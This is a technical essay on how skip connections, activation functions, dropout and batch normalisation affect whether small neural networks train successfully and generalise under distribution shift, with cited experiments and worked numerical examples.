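By the counting argument used earlier for spare units, skip connections make an unneeded layer easier to switch off, but by less than it seems. If w numbers travel along the identity path and the block has k hidden units, all w × k weights in U must be zero for the block to add nothing. A plain layer needs w² exact values to copy w numbers, so a block as wide as the path (k = w) needs just as many, unless the designer gives it a single adjustable scale that switches it off when set to zero. Skip connections help more in training, because U can start at zero and a penalty on large weights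 pulls it back toward zero. A plain deep network can't start a layer at zero without blocking the signal.

Starting output weights at zero also removes one danger under distribution shift. The silent third unit in the |x| example did harm only because its output weight wasn't zero. If that weight starts at zero and the unit stays silent on every training example, the weight gets no gradient and stays at zero, so the unit doesn't affect the network's output on any input.

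A skip connection can even make a minimal network robust. The two-unit network with biases could fit |x| in training and still go wrong farther out, where the unit that supplied the straight part of the line switched off. With a direct connection from input to output, the network

f(x) = ax + b + c·ReLU(wx + d)

needs only one hidden unit, since |x| = −x + 2·ReLU(x). Its output can bend in only one place. To fit |x| on the training range, it has to bend at zero, with a slope of −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so any exact fit is correct for every x. The skip connection supplies the straight part without a unit that could switch off. Adding a spare hidden unit brings the wrong fits back.

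The opposite can happen when the shortcut is linear, because the direct connection can then fit the training data by itself. This may make the shortcut even easier to learn than it is for a plain MLP.

### What experiments show

*The Study of the Influence of Architecture on Effectiveness* (Kolbusz, Różycki and Bartczak, 2018) gives the most direct comparison of success rates. They trained small networks to reproduce two bumpy surfaces, the Rastrigin and Schwefel functions, with two or three inputs. In the networks with skip connections, every layer received the network's inputs and the outputs of all earlier layers through trainable weights rather than identity paths. They ran each setting 100 times and counted a run as successful if its error fell below 0.01.

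At equal numbers of units, the differences were enormous. On the two-input Rastrigin function, plain networks with four layers of two units succeeded in 3% of runs, against 98% with skip connections. With six such layers, the figures were 0% and 100%. But skip connections add weights. By the layer sizes, the four-layer plain network has 27 weights and the other has 59. A fairer comparison matches networks by success rate and asks how many weights each kind needs:

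| Surface | Plain MLP | Success | With skip connections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin, 2 inputs | 2 layers of 8, 105 weights | 93% | 2 layers of 4, 51 weights | 94% |
| Rastrigin, 3 inputs | 2 layers of 8, 113 weights | 97% | 2 layers of 6, 100 weights | 97% |
| Schwefel, 2 inputs | 2 layers of 8, 105 weights | 83% | 2 layers of 3, 36 weights | 82% |
| Schwefel, 3 inputs | 2 layers of 8, 113 weights | 45% | 2 layers of 5, 79 weights | 44% |

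Skip connections still come out ahead, but by a factor that ranges from about 1.1 to 3.

Plain MLPs with six layers of seven units succeeded in all 100 of Kolbusz and colleagues' runs on the two-input Rastrigin function, which contradicts their conclusion that plain MLPs with six or more hidden layers are practically impossible to train. The failures were concentrated in very narrow networks, some of which may have been too small to fit the surface. It is also not entirely clear which plain networks they trained, because the weight counts they list don't match the layer sizes. They report a 20% success rate for a plain network with one unit per layer, which is odd because such a network responds only to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

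In *Analysis of the Gradient Descent Algorithm for a Deep Neural Network Model*, E, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained residual networks of up to 100 blocks to learn ReLU(x₁), a function that a single hidden unit can compute. Each block had one hidden unit, with input weights V that started random and output weights U that started at zero. Gradient descent fitted the training data, but as depth increased, the error on new inputs from the same distribution levelled off above zero. Adding a suitable penalty on the weights kept this error very small at every depth.

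This is because training was lazy, as in a very wide network. V hardly changed, and the network did about as well as one whose V was frozen. For a related network with skip connections, E and colleagues proved that enough depth guarantees a perfect fit, even if the layers are barely wider than the input. The guarantee requires a depth of at least order n³ for n training examples, or a million layers for 100 examples, ignoring constants. They also proved that the resulting network generalises no better than one with random, untrained features.

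Both experiments support the claim that skip connections raise P(fits the training data), but neither tested a distribution shift or measured P(robust given that it fits). The |x| example is an argument about exact fits and doesn't give a success rate. *Selection of Proper Neural Network Sizes and Architectures* (Hunter, Yu and colleagues, 2012) suggests using as few units as possible as a partial remedy for networks that fit their training data but respond badly to new patterns. Skip connections make that advice easier to follow because they let smaller networks train.

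## How much depends on the activation function?

No ReLU network with finitely many units can match x² exactly, because its output consists of straight pieces and x² curves everywhere. With enough pieces, it can follow the curve very closely over a training range such as −1 to 1. Nothing in training makes it bend again beyond x = 1. If it continues with slope 2, the slope of x² at that edge, it outputs 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9. At x = 10 it outputs 19 instead of 100.

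With an activation that squares its input, the minimal network that computes x² everywhere has one hidden unit and no biases. No finite ReLU network can do this, so the rule has no minimal ReLU network.

### Far from the training data

Every ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any ray (a straight line outwards from the origin), because it has only finitely many linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and lazy training, the slope along a ray approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In their experiments, across many widths and depths, the output became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the training range.

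A ReLU network can stay correct on inputs larger than those it was trained on only if the rule is nearly linear along rays from the origin. The sum of the inputs' absolute values has this property, and with suitable settings the networks extrapolated it correctly. They failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

The same kind of network can fail even on a linear rule. Xu and colleagues proved that it learns such a rule everywhere if it has enough training data and the data cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to values of one sign, the errors were much larger. The minimal network is safer for linear rules because it has no hidden layer, and d independent examples determine its d weights even if every input is positive.

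| Activation | Output far out along a ray | Rules it can follow there |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A straight line | Linear rules, absolute values |
| tanh, sigmoid | A constant | Rules that level off |
| Squaring, one hidden layer | A parabola | Quadratic rules |
| Cosine | Keeps oscillating | Periodic rules |

Trained networks roughly followed this pattern. Those with tanh units extrapolated only the tanh function, and only if the training range was wide enough. Networks with cosine units were so hard to train when they had many inputs that Xu and colleagues only tried them with one or two.

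With squaring units, extra width does no harm, because a network with one input and one hidden layer computes ax² + bx + c however many hidden units it has, and three exact training points determine a, b and c. Extra depth does do harm. Networks with two layers of weights extrapolated quadratic rules well, but those with four did not. A four-layer network squares three times, so it can produce powers up to x⁸. If a quadratic is within 0.01 of x² on [−1, 1], it is off by at most 0.17 at x = 3. A polynomial of degree eight that fits just as closely can be off by 6,659.

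### Inputs with many dimensions

Moving along a ray means multiplying every input by the same number. Images usually change in other ways, such as added noise, rotation or a different drawing style. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied such shifts with convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction one can make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

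Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions found in the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, largely determine the output. A network's output can therefore flatten out even if its activation function is unbounded, as ReLU is. The drift is only a tendency, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

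A network that predicts a constant is not robust, because the constant is usually wrong, but its designer can at least choose the constant. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. The best constant policy is therefore to abstain, so a network that drifts towards the constant becomes more likely to abstain.

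### Activation and simplicity bias

The activation also affects which functions a network favours within the training range. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for MLPs with two inputs and evaluated each network on a grid of points to produce a greyscale picture of its function. They measured the picture's complexity by the frequencies of its component waves, the order of its component polynomials and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

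| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size |
| Smooth variants of ReLU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| tanh, Gaussian or sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More width | No effect |
| Skip connections | Low at every depth, whatever the activation |
| Layers that multiply signals together | Higher, even with ReLU |

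With ReLU, scaling up the weights and biases together changes the picture's contrast but not its pattern, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). With tanh, multiplying them by ten makes each unit rise from −0.9 to 0.9 over a tenth of the distance, so it becomes nearly a step.

The result for width supports the view that adding units leaves the function prior roughly unchanged. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the contributions of many units averaging out, but that explanation can't apply to networks with two or three units.

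The researchers then trained MLPs on a task that needs a complex function. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer was "yes" if their sum, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. The answer alternates faster as M falls from 10 to 7 to 4. ReLU networks solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two versions, these networks could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples from the same distribution. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers multiplied each unit's input by a well-chosen constant, which had to be larger for the harder versions. Others failed with every constant tested, so the right level of complexity isn't enough to solve the task.

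Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency, and found it practically useless because many functions fit the training data and the network was no more likely to learn one than another.

The same constant affected shortcut learning. In one task, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour beside it predicted the label. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, a small constant made the networks rely on the colour. Accuracy on the digit, measured on images with random colours, peaked at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones.

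### Learning the activation from data

Teney, Jiang and colleagues used a search to design the whole activation function in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), representing it as a line with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the activation fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the activation to reduce the error on held-out data.

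For classifying images, the search found little improvement over ReLU. If it started from ReLU, it ended with a smooth variant already in wide use. The gains were larger when an MLP with four hidden layers had to output the class as a single number from 0 to 9:

| Test accuracy on | ReLU | Activation learned on the same data | Activation learned on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% | 61.0% |
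| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Small photographs | 16.1% | 22.6% | 19.2% |

The activation function that raised accuracy on house numbers by 11 points lowered it by 16 on handwritten digits, although both tasks involve reading digits. An activation function learned on all four data sets together was not meaningfully better than ReLU on average (0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5). Activation functions learned on modular addition resembled sine waves, and their frequency depended on the modulus.

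The shortcut test used collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In training, both parts predicted which of ten classes a collage belonged to. The network was an MLP with one layer of 32 units, as described in the supplement to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* With ReLU, it relied entirely on the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph predicted the class, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. This is the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in much larger networks.

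An activation function learned for the photographs raised accuracy on these shifted collages, but not to the level of a ReLU network trained on collages where only the photograph was informative. The improvement also depended on stopping training early, because the network eventually went back to relying mainly on the digit.

The search chose this activation using validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the class. It therefore needed labelled examples of the shift that the network was supposed to handle. A practitioner who has such examples could add them to the training data to rule out the shortcut directly. Teney and colleagues show that the activation can change which of two rules a small network learns, but they do not claim to have a method for handling distribution shift.

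### The Game of Life with other activations

For the Game of Life, a network must detect when the neighbour count is neither too low nor too high, which takes two ReLU units. Ahmed and Davis tried ten activations in the layout that is minimal for ReLU. Springer and Kenyon had succeeded in 4.7% of runs with that layout. Each of the first six rows of the table comes from 128 runs, and each of the others from 16. "Later weights" are those after the first layer.

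| Activation | Trainable numbers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomial, everything trainable | 34 | 100% |
| Quadratic polynomial, later weights frozen | 29 | 100% |
| Quadratic polynomial, coefficients frozen | 25 | 78% |
| ReLU with a trainable slope below zero | 28 | 97% |
| The same, later weights frozen | 23 | 100% |
| The same, slope frozen at 0.25 | 25 | 59% |
| Squaring | 25 | 94% |
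| SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU | 25 | 94% |
| Absolute value | 25 | 50% |
| Leaky ReLU (small fixed slope below zero) | 25 | 25% |
| CELU (levels off at −1) | 25 | 6% |
| ReLU, tanh or sigmoid | 25 | 0% |

Squaring succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and ReLU in none. Squaring adds no parameters, so extra parameters can't be the main explanation for the difference. Chance is also unlikely, since the 95% intervals for the success rates are 72% to 99% for squaring and 0% to 19% for ReLU.

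Squaring does build in much of the rule. With n and c again standing for the live neighbours and the cell's own state, let s = n + c/2. A cell is alive at the next step exactly when s is 2.5, 3 or 3.5, so

0.6 − (s − 3)²

is positive for those cells and negative for all others. One squaring unit can compute this, and the whole network needs only 12 weights, or 14 if it keeps the extra layer of the ReLU layout. The 25-weight network is therefore minimal for ReLU but overparameterised for squaring, with twice as many first-layer units as it needs. Ahmed and Davis present their results as successes of minimal networks, but by the definition used here, the squaring and polynomial networks had a spare unit.

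The band shape doesn't fully explain the differences in success. The ReLU with a trainable slope can gain the same advantage by learning to turn upwards below zero. It did so only occasionally, yet it succeeded in almost every run. A non-zero slope also gives silent units a gradient, so training can revive them. But the absolute value has both this property and the band shape, and it succeeded only half the time.

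Some of the differences probably come from the training settings. Ahmed and Davis used the same learning rate for every activation. Bibin and Dereventsov, who tuned the learning rate and used tanh only in the first layer, succeeded in 89% of runs with tanh and 24% with ReLU. If ReLU's true success rate were 24%, all 16 runs in a batch would fail only 1.2% of the time. Ahmed and Davis's comparison therefore shows that some activations train far more reliably under one set of settings, but not how well each could do with settings tuned for it.

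Widening the polynomial network brought no visible benefit, whereas ReLU networks improve greatly with extra units. At most densities of live cells, the polynomial network succeeded in all 16 runs at its original size. When the width was doubled, the success rate fell from 94% to 69% at a density of 0.35, and from 75% to 56% at 0.90. These batches are too small to show that width does harm.

### Units built for arithmetic

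Research on arithmetic comes closest to measuring how often runs end in a robust solution. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports that most ordinary networks can fit training data that require arithmetic, and many also handle new numbers in the same range. Outside that range, recurrent networks with tanh or sigmoid units fail badly. The paper proposes the NALU, a unit with one part that adds and subtracts, another that multiplies and divides, and a trainable gate that selects between them. The NALU's weights come from functions that favour −1, 0 and 1, the values required for exact arithmetic.

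Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, tested how often such units work. Each input was a list of 100 numbers. The network had to find two overlapping stretches of the list, sum each and combine the two sums. The training numbers lay between 1 and 2, and the test numbers between 2 and 6. A run counted as a success if its test error was below that of a nearly perfect network, whose weights for the two sums were off by only 0.00001. Each success rate comes from 100 runs:

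| Operation | Two linear layers | Units for that kind of operation | NALU, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Subtraction | 7% | 100% | 14% |
| Multiplication | – | 31% | 0% |
| Division | – | 0% | 0% |

The NALU contains the units in the middle column, so it can represent every solution they can. It does worse because it also has to learn which operation to use. In later tests, its gate selected the operation almost at random.

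Linear layers usually fail at subtraction for a different reason. In 93 of the 100 runs, training didn't reach the required precision. The correct rule is linear and the training data determine it, so a perfect fit would also have been correct on the larger numbers.

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, then designed a unit that only multiplies. For inputs zᵢ and weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, it computes the product of the factors

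wᵢzᵢ + 1 − wᵢ.

In the new unit, a weight of 1 includes the input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The design omits division because dividing by numbers near zero makes the output explode and training unstable. On the function (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the new unit succeeded in 94 of 100 runs, compared with 26 for the NALU and 13 for the NALU's multiplying part alone.

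Unneeded inputs can cause larger errors in a product than in a sum. Suppose ten of them each have the value 5 and a leftover weight of 0.1. In a sum, they add 5 to the output. In this product, each multiplies the output by 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, for a combined factor of about 29. Madsen and Johansen therefore add a penalty that pushes every weight to exactly 0 or 1. They describe their unit as the first that can learn to multiply when the hidden layer is large.

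Researchers kept trying to make these units more reliable. *iNALU* (2020) reports an improved NALU that did much better on a two-input task, where the original had unacceptable errors for every range of numbers tested. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) points out that researchers had no standard way to measure extrapolation, and that some used 100 seeds while others used 10. Succeeding on all 10 seeds is still consistent with a true success rate of 72%. *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity* (2022) adopts Madsen and Johansen's measure and requires training and test ranges that don't overlap.

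### Can the data choose the activation?

In all these cases, a small network extrapolated well only if its activation function matched the task, and that match came from knowing the rule or having examples of the shift. The arithmetic units did best when the designer had already picked the operation.

A designer without such knowledge could try several activations and keep the one that fits with the fewest units. This works for x² on [−1, 1], which one squaring unit fits exactly, while 20 line segments joining points on the curve still miss it by up to 0.0025.

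But suppose the correct rule is x² only between −1 and 1, and 2|x| − 1 everywhere else. Up to a constant factor, this is the Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. It is identical to x² on the training range, so the squaring unit still fits perfectly and is still the smallest choice. At x = 3 the correct answer is now 5, which the ReLU network outputs, while the squaring unit outputs 9. Neither the training data nor the size of the network can determine which continuation is right, so the designer has to know something about the rule outside the training range.

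## Do dropout and batch normalisation favour robust solutions?

Dropout and batch normalisation change how a network trains, so they can affect both how often it fits the training data and which rule it learns. Unlike the activation function, they barely change which functions the network can compute.

At each training step, dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability p, independently of the others, and updates only the weights of the units that remain. After training, the network uses all its units, with their outgoing weights multiplied by 1 − p to keep the output at the same average level. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout to stop units from depending on particular other units. It used rates of 50% for hidden units and 20% for inputs.

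In a minimal network, however, the units have to depend on one another. If the correct rule needs all h units, dropout at rate p leaves them all active in a training step with probability (1 − p)^h. At p = 0.5, that probability is 25% for a two-unit network computing XOR and 0.4% for an eight-unit network computing eight-bit parity.

### What dropout does to a minimal network

The missing units affect the final network as well as the training steps. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, showed that for a network with one hidden layer and squared error, dropout on average adds this penalty to the error:

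p/(1 − p) × Σ (squared outgoing weight × mean squared output of the unit).

In the exact XOR solution ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), each unit outputs 1 on one of the four rows, so at p = 0.5 the dropout penalty is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25 and no penalty. The exact solution therefore has a higher training loss under dropout than a constant guess.

If we keep the two hidden units unchanged, the best compromise is to lower both output weights to 1/3 and set the output bias to 1/3. Spare units reduce the damage. The table shows the best compromise when half the hidden units copy one of the original two and half copy the other.

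| Hidden units | Output when the answer is 0 | Output when the answer is 1 | Output at (10, 0), where the absolute difference is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 8.42 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.81 |

All three networks classify the four XOR inputs correctly with a threshold of 0.5. But if the task is to compute the absolute difference, the two-unit network is badly wrong when the inputs grow. A designer could avoid this error by switching dropout off for the last part of training.

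### Dropout needs redundancy

Wide networks can lose many units without much harm, even if they trained without dropout. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied what happens when one removes units from a trained network and rescales the rest. For one hidden layer, rich training and a small enough learning rate, they proved that the error changes by at most a constant times

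√(log M / M),

where M is the number of units left. Going from 100 remaining units to 10,000 makes this bound about seven times smaller. The original number of units hardly matters.

The bound gives little information about small M, and Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) found in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* that the stability often fails in practice. Sufficiently wide networks trained on handwritten digits could lose half the units in every layer with almost no change in error, but networks of moderate width and networks trained on a harder set of photographs could not.

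Guarantees for training with dropout also require wide networks. *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training* (Mianjy and Arora, 2020) proves that dropout succeeds in lazily trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer if the data meet a separability condition and the network has thousands of units or more. The theorem doesn't show that narrower networks fail.

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) is more closely related to the question of minimal size. The student and teacher networks each have one hidden layer of S-shaped units, and each training step uses a new example. Early in training, every student unit resembles an average of all the teacher's units, and the error stops falling for a while. Without dropout, small differences between the student's units then grow until each specialises in a different teacher unit.

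Mori and Mignacco analysed this transition for students of exactly the teacher's size, with a small learning rate. If dropout switches off too many units, the differences die out instead of growing, and the student never specialises. Dropout can therefore trap an exact-size network on a plateau, in addition to the existing risk of spurious local minima.

Spare units and noisy labels make dropout more useful. When the teacher network had one unit and the student network had two, keeping each unit active 68% of the time gave a much lower error than using no dropout. Without dropout, both units learned from the same noisy examples and picked up similar random errors. With dropout, their errors were less alike and partly cancelled. When the labels had little noise, little or no dropout worked best.

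Dropout may also help partly by compensating for a poorly chosen learning rate. Mori and Mignacco calculated that dropout is unnecessary at the start of training if the learning rate is well tuned. They measured error only on the training distribution, so these results don't show whether dropout makes the student robust.

In the simulations of *Analysis of Dropout in Online Learning* (2017), plain training without dropout could not eliminate the redundant weights of an oversized student network, which left a larger error. Theory on how dropout should change with width is recent. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) is, by its own account, the first theoretical work on how dropout scales to large networks.

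### Narrow and deep networks

In a deep network, dropout can cut every connection between input and output. Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, calculated how often this happens, using percolation theory, which began as a way to model the flow of fluid through a porous material. If a network has L hidden layers of W units, a path is missing only when some layer loses all its units. The chance that at least one path survives is therefore

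(1 − p^W)^L.

| Network, with p = 0.5 | All units survive | Some path survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 2 units | 25% | 75% |
| 3 layers of 2 units | 1.6% | 42% |
| 10 layers of 2 units | 0.0001% | 5.6% |
| 10 layers of 10 units | almost never | 99% |

The network in the second row has the same shape as the six-unit network that computes eight-bit parity by repeated distances. In more than half of all training steps, its output wouldn't depend on the input. If it had no biases, those steps would leave its weights unchanged. Devlin and Sanders argue less formally that networks with biases have a similar problem.

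A little extra width solves the problem of missing paths, because the width required grows only with the logarithm of the depth. With 128 layers and p = 0.5, at least one path survives in 37% of steps at a width of 7 and 88% at a width of 10. A skip connection that dropout doesn't affect would guarantee a path. But a surviving path isn't enough to compute the correct rule, so a minimal network has trouble long before it loses its last path. Devlin and Sanders say they haven't shown that practical networks are narrow and deep enough for missing paths to slow training.

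### Which rules survive dropout

Dropout also changes which rule a network learns. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) analysed dropout in terms of interactions between inputs. An interaction of order k is a joint effect of k inputs that no smaller group of them can explain. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, XOR is a pure interaction of order 2, because neither input alone helps predict the answer.

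If dropout sets each input to zero with probability p, all k inputs in an interaction are kept with probability (1 − p)^k. Lengerich and colleagues proved that dropout multiplies the interaction's signal by this factor on average. At p = 0.5, a single input keeps 50% of its signal, a pair 25% and a group of four 6.25%. Gradients shrink in the same way, so the network learns interactions among more inputs more slowly, and more training data doesn't remove this bias.

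They argue that the shrinkage balances the number of possible interactions, which grows quickly with k. The balance is only rough. With 25 inputs there are 25 single effects and 300 pairs. Multiplying by (1 − p)^k at p = 0.5 reduces these to 12.5 and 75, and the product keeps rising until k = 8.

Their experiments broadly support this. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units on pure noise, where any pattern is spurious, and dropout suppressed high-order interactions the most. They also added k random features and a new class to a set of newsgroup posts. The new class was the correct label whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3.

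For robustness, everything depends on whether the correct rule or the shortcut has the higher order. Let the answer in training always be the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and let a third input, x₃, match it 90% of the time. A network that relies on one of these rules has to guess whenever dropout removes an input it needs, and guesses are right half the time:

| Input dropout rate | Accuracy in training, XOR of x₁ and x₂ | Accuracy in training, x₃ alone |
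|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 86% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

A dropout rate above 20% makes x₃ a better predictor than XOR in training. This favours the shortcut if XOR is the robust rule, but it favours the robust solution if x₃ is the robust feature and the XOR pattern is a coincidence that disappears under the shift. In general, a single input that is right with probability a predicts better than a perfect XOR when the dropout rate p satisfies 1 − p < 2a − 1.

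A larger network could do better than either rule alone by using XOR when both inputs are present and x₃ when one is missing. No inputs are missing after training, so it would then follow XOR. A network with only enough units for XOR has little capacity to learn the x₃ rule as well, so input dropout is riskier for a minimal network.

Gradient descent already tends to learn the linear shortcut first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a sample large enough to learn XOR alone is not enough when the data also contain a linear shortcut. Input dropout would add to this bias.

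Dropping hidden units has a less predictable effect, because k is then the number of interacting hidden units rather than inputs. A single unit such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) already combines two inputs, and dropout removes it as often as a unit that depends only on x₃.

### Spurious inputs and silent units

Input dropout can make a network less robust even when every rule is linear. In linear regression it acts like a penalty on squared weights, with a strength of p/(1 − p) if the inputs have variance 1. In the earlier example, the label is x and a spurious input y has a correlation of 0.9 with x. Without dropout, the minimal linear network gives y a weight of zero. At p = 0.5, the weights become 0.37 on x and 0.28 on y. If the correlation then disappears, this network's mean squared error rises from 0.15 to 0.47, while the network trained without dropout still has zero error.

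Spreading the weight does help, however, when x is missing and the network receives zero in its place. The error is then 1 for the network trained without dropout and 0.57 for the one trained with it. Dropout prepares a network for missing inputs, which is a different shift from a broken correlation.

Dropout also does not remove the silent spare unit in the |x| example. In Arora and colleagues' formula, a unit's penalty is proportional to its mean squared output on the training data, which is zero for a silent unit.

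### Measured effects of dropout under shift

The evidence under distribution shift is mixed and comes mostly from large pretrained models. *Dropout Prompt Learning* (2025) adapts a model that connects images with text, then tests it on the classes used for adaptation and on new ones. Ordinary dropout at a 50% rate lowered accuracy from 83.82% to 82.71% on the familiar classes and from 75.50% to 73.45% on the new ones. A 30% rate did less harm. An adaptive version, which treats pieces of the input differently according to their importance, raised accuracy to 85.34% and 77.38% respectively, so what dropout removes can matter more than whether it is used.

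*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) suggests that dropout may cause the losses by disrupting features the model learned in pretraining. Its alternative randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during further training instead of switching units off. The paper reports that the resets must be very frequent to help on unfamiliar kinds of images.

*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (2024) masks more than 90% of the units in a pretrained network's representation to help it handle test data from a different distribution than the training data. Such a high rate makes sense only when the representation is highly redundant. At 90% dropout, a layer of 2,000 units would keep about 200 at each step, while a two-unit layer would keep both units only 1% of the time.

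*Tasting the cake* (2021) reports that a dropout rate of 50% greatly improved a supervised network's accuracy on distorted structural brain scans, but didn't help on a second, noisier kind of scan that summarises brain activity.

For MLPs, the measurements are mostly of ordinary test accuracy. In the original dropout paper, dropout reduced the test errors of a pretrained MLP with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units from about 118 to about 92 on handwritten digits. Shah and colleagues found that light dropout did not stop MLPs from relying entirely on the simplest feature. All these networks were far from minimal. Nobody seems to have trained a minimal MLP many times with and without dropout and counted how many runs found robust solutions.

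### How batch normalisation works

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch, the group of examples in one training step. For each unit, it usually works as follows:

1. Compute the unit's weighted sum z for every example in the batch.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of these sums.
3. Replace each z by (z − μ)/s, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)
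4. Multiply by a trainable scale γ, add a trainable shift β, and apply the activation function.

During training, the program also keeps running averages of μ and s. After training it uses these averages, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other inputs are in the batch.

With stored values, the whole procedure reduces to an ordinary unit. If z = w·x + b, then

γ(z − μ)/s + β = (γ/s)w·x + γ(b − μ)/s + β.

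For example, take z = 6x + 1 with μ = 3, s = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The normalised unit computes (6x + 1 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = 3x − 0.5, the same as a plain unit with a weight of 3 and a bias of −0.5. Any network with batch normalisation therefore has an equivalent without it, of the same width and depth. Batch normalisation changes how the network trains but not which functions it can compute, provided that the units have biases.

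The proviso matters for |x|, where leaving out the biases guarantees that a network that fits the training data is also correct elsewhere. Batch normalisation can remove that guarantee, because subtracting μ and adding β gives each unit a bias.

### Possible benefits for small networks

Batch normalisation should prevent some of the bad initialisations that make minimal networks fail. In the minimal Game of Life network, the unit v outputs zero on every patch in at least one initialisation in eight. With batch normalisation, the scale γ usually starts at 1 and the shift β at 0, so v's normalised sum has mean zero over the batch. Unless the sum is the same for every patch, it is positive for some patches and v gets a gradient.

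The same argument applies to silent spare units. A normalised ReLU starts with its bend inside the range of the training data, where training can correct its effects. Later training steps can still push the bend out of that range by making the learned shift β strongly negative.

Rescaling also makes comparisons between widths fairer. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by five multiplies both z − μ and s by five, so the output stays the same. Batch normalisation would therefore have cancelled the larger starting signals in Springer and Kenyon's wide networks.

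These benefits follow from the formulas, but their effect on success rates is unknown. There seem to be no controlled tests of how batch normalisation affects a minimal MLP's ability to fit the training data or its robustness.

### When the stored statistics are wrong

A distribution shift can make the stored μ and s wrong for the new inputs. One remedy is to re-estimate them from a batch of new inputs, which doesn't require labels. Whether this helps depends on what has changed.

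In a simple example, a unit's sum z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on +1 for "yes" inputs and −1 for "no" inputs. Both kinds of input are equally common in training, so the stored mean is 0. The network outputs "yes" when the normalised sum is positive.

| Change in the inputs | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
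| Every sum rises by 1 | 75.0% | 97.7% |
| Every sum rises by 2 | 51.1% | 97.7% |
| 90% of inputs are now "yes" | 97.7% | 69.0% |
| Every sum rises by 1 and 90% are "yes" | 95.0% | 69.0% |

Re-estimation fully corrects a uniform change, such as brighter images might cause. But when the mix of answers changes, the new mean moves towards the more common answer, and the network misclassifies about a third of the "yes" inputs. The table is for a single unit and a large batch, so it shows when re-estimation helps or hurts, but not how much it would change the accuracy of a real image network.

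Dropout can make the stored statistics wrong even without a shift. Suppose a batch-normalised unit receives the output of the exact two-unit XOR network. With dropout at p = 0.5 and the outputs of the remaining units doubled to compensate, this signal has a variance of 0.75 in training but only 0.25 once dropout is off. If the computation is spread over 200 units, the training variance is 0.255, so the mismatch almost disappears. Dropout and batch normalisation therefore also work better together when the network has spare units.

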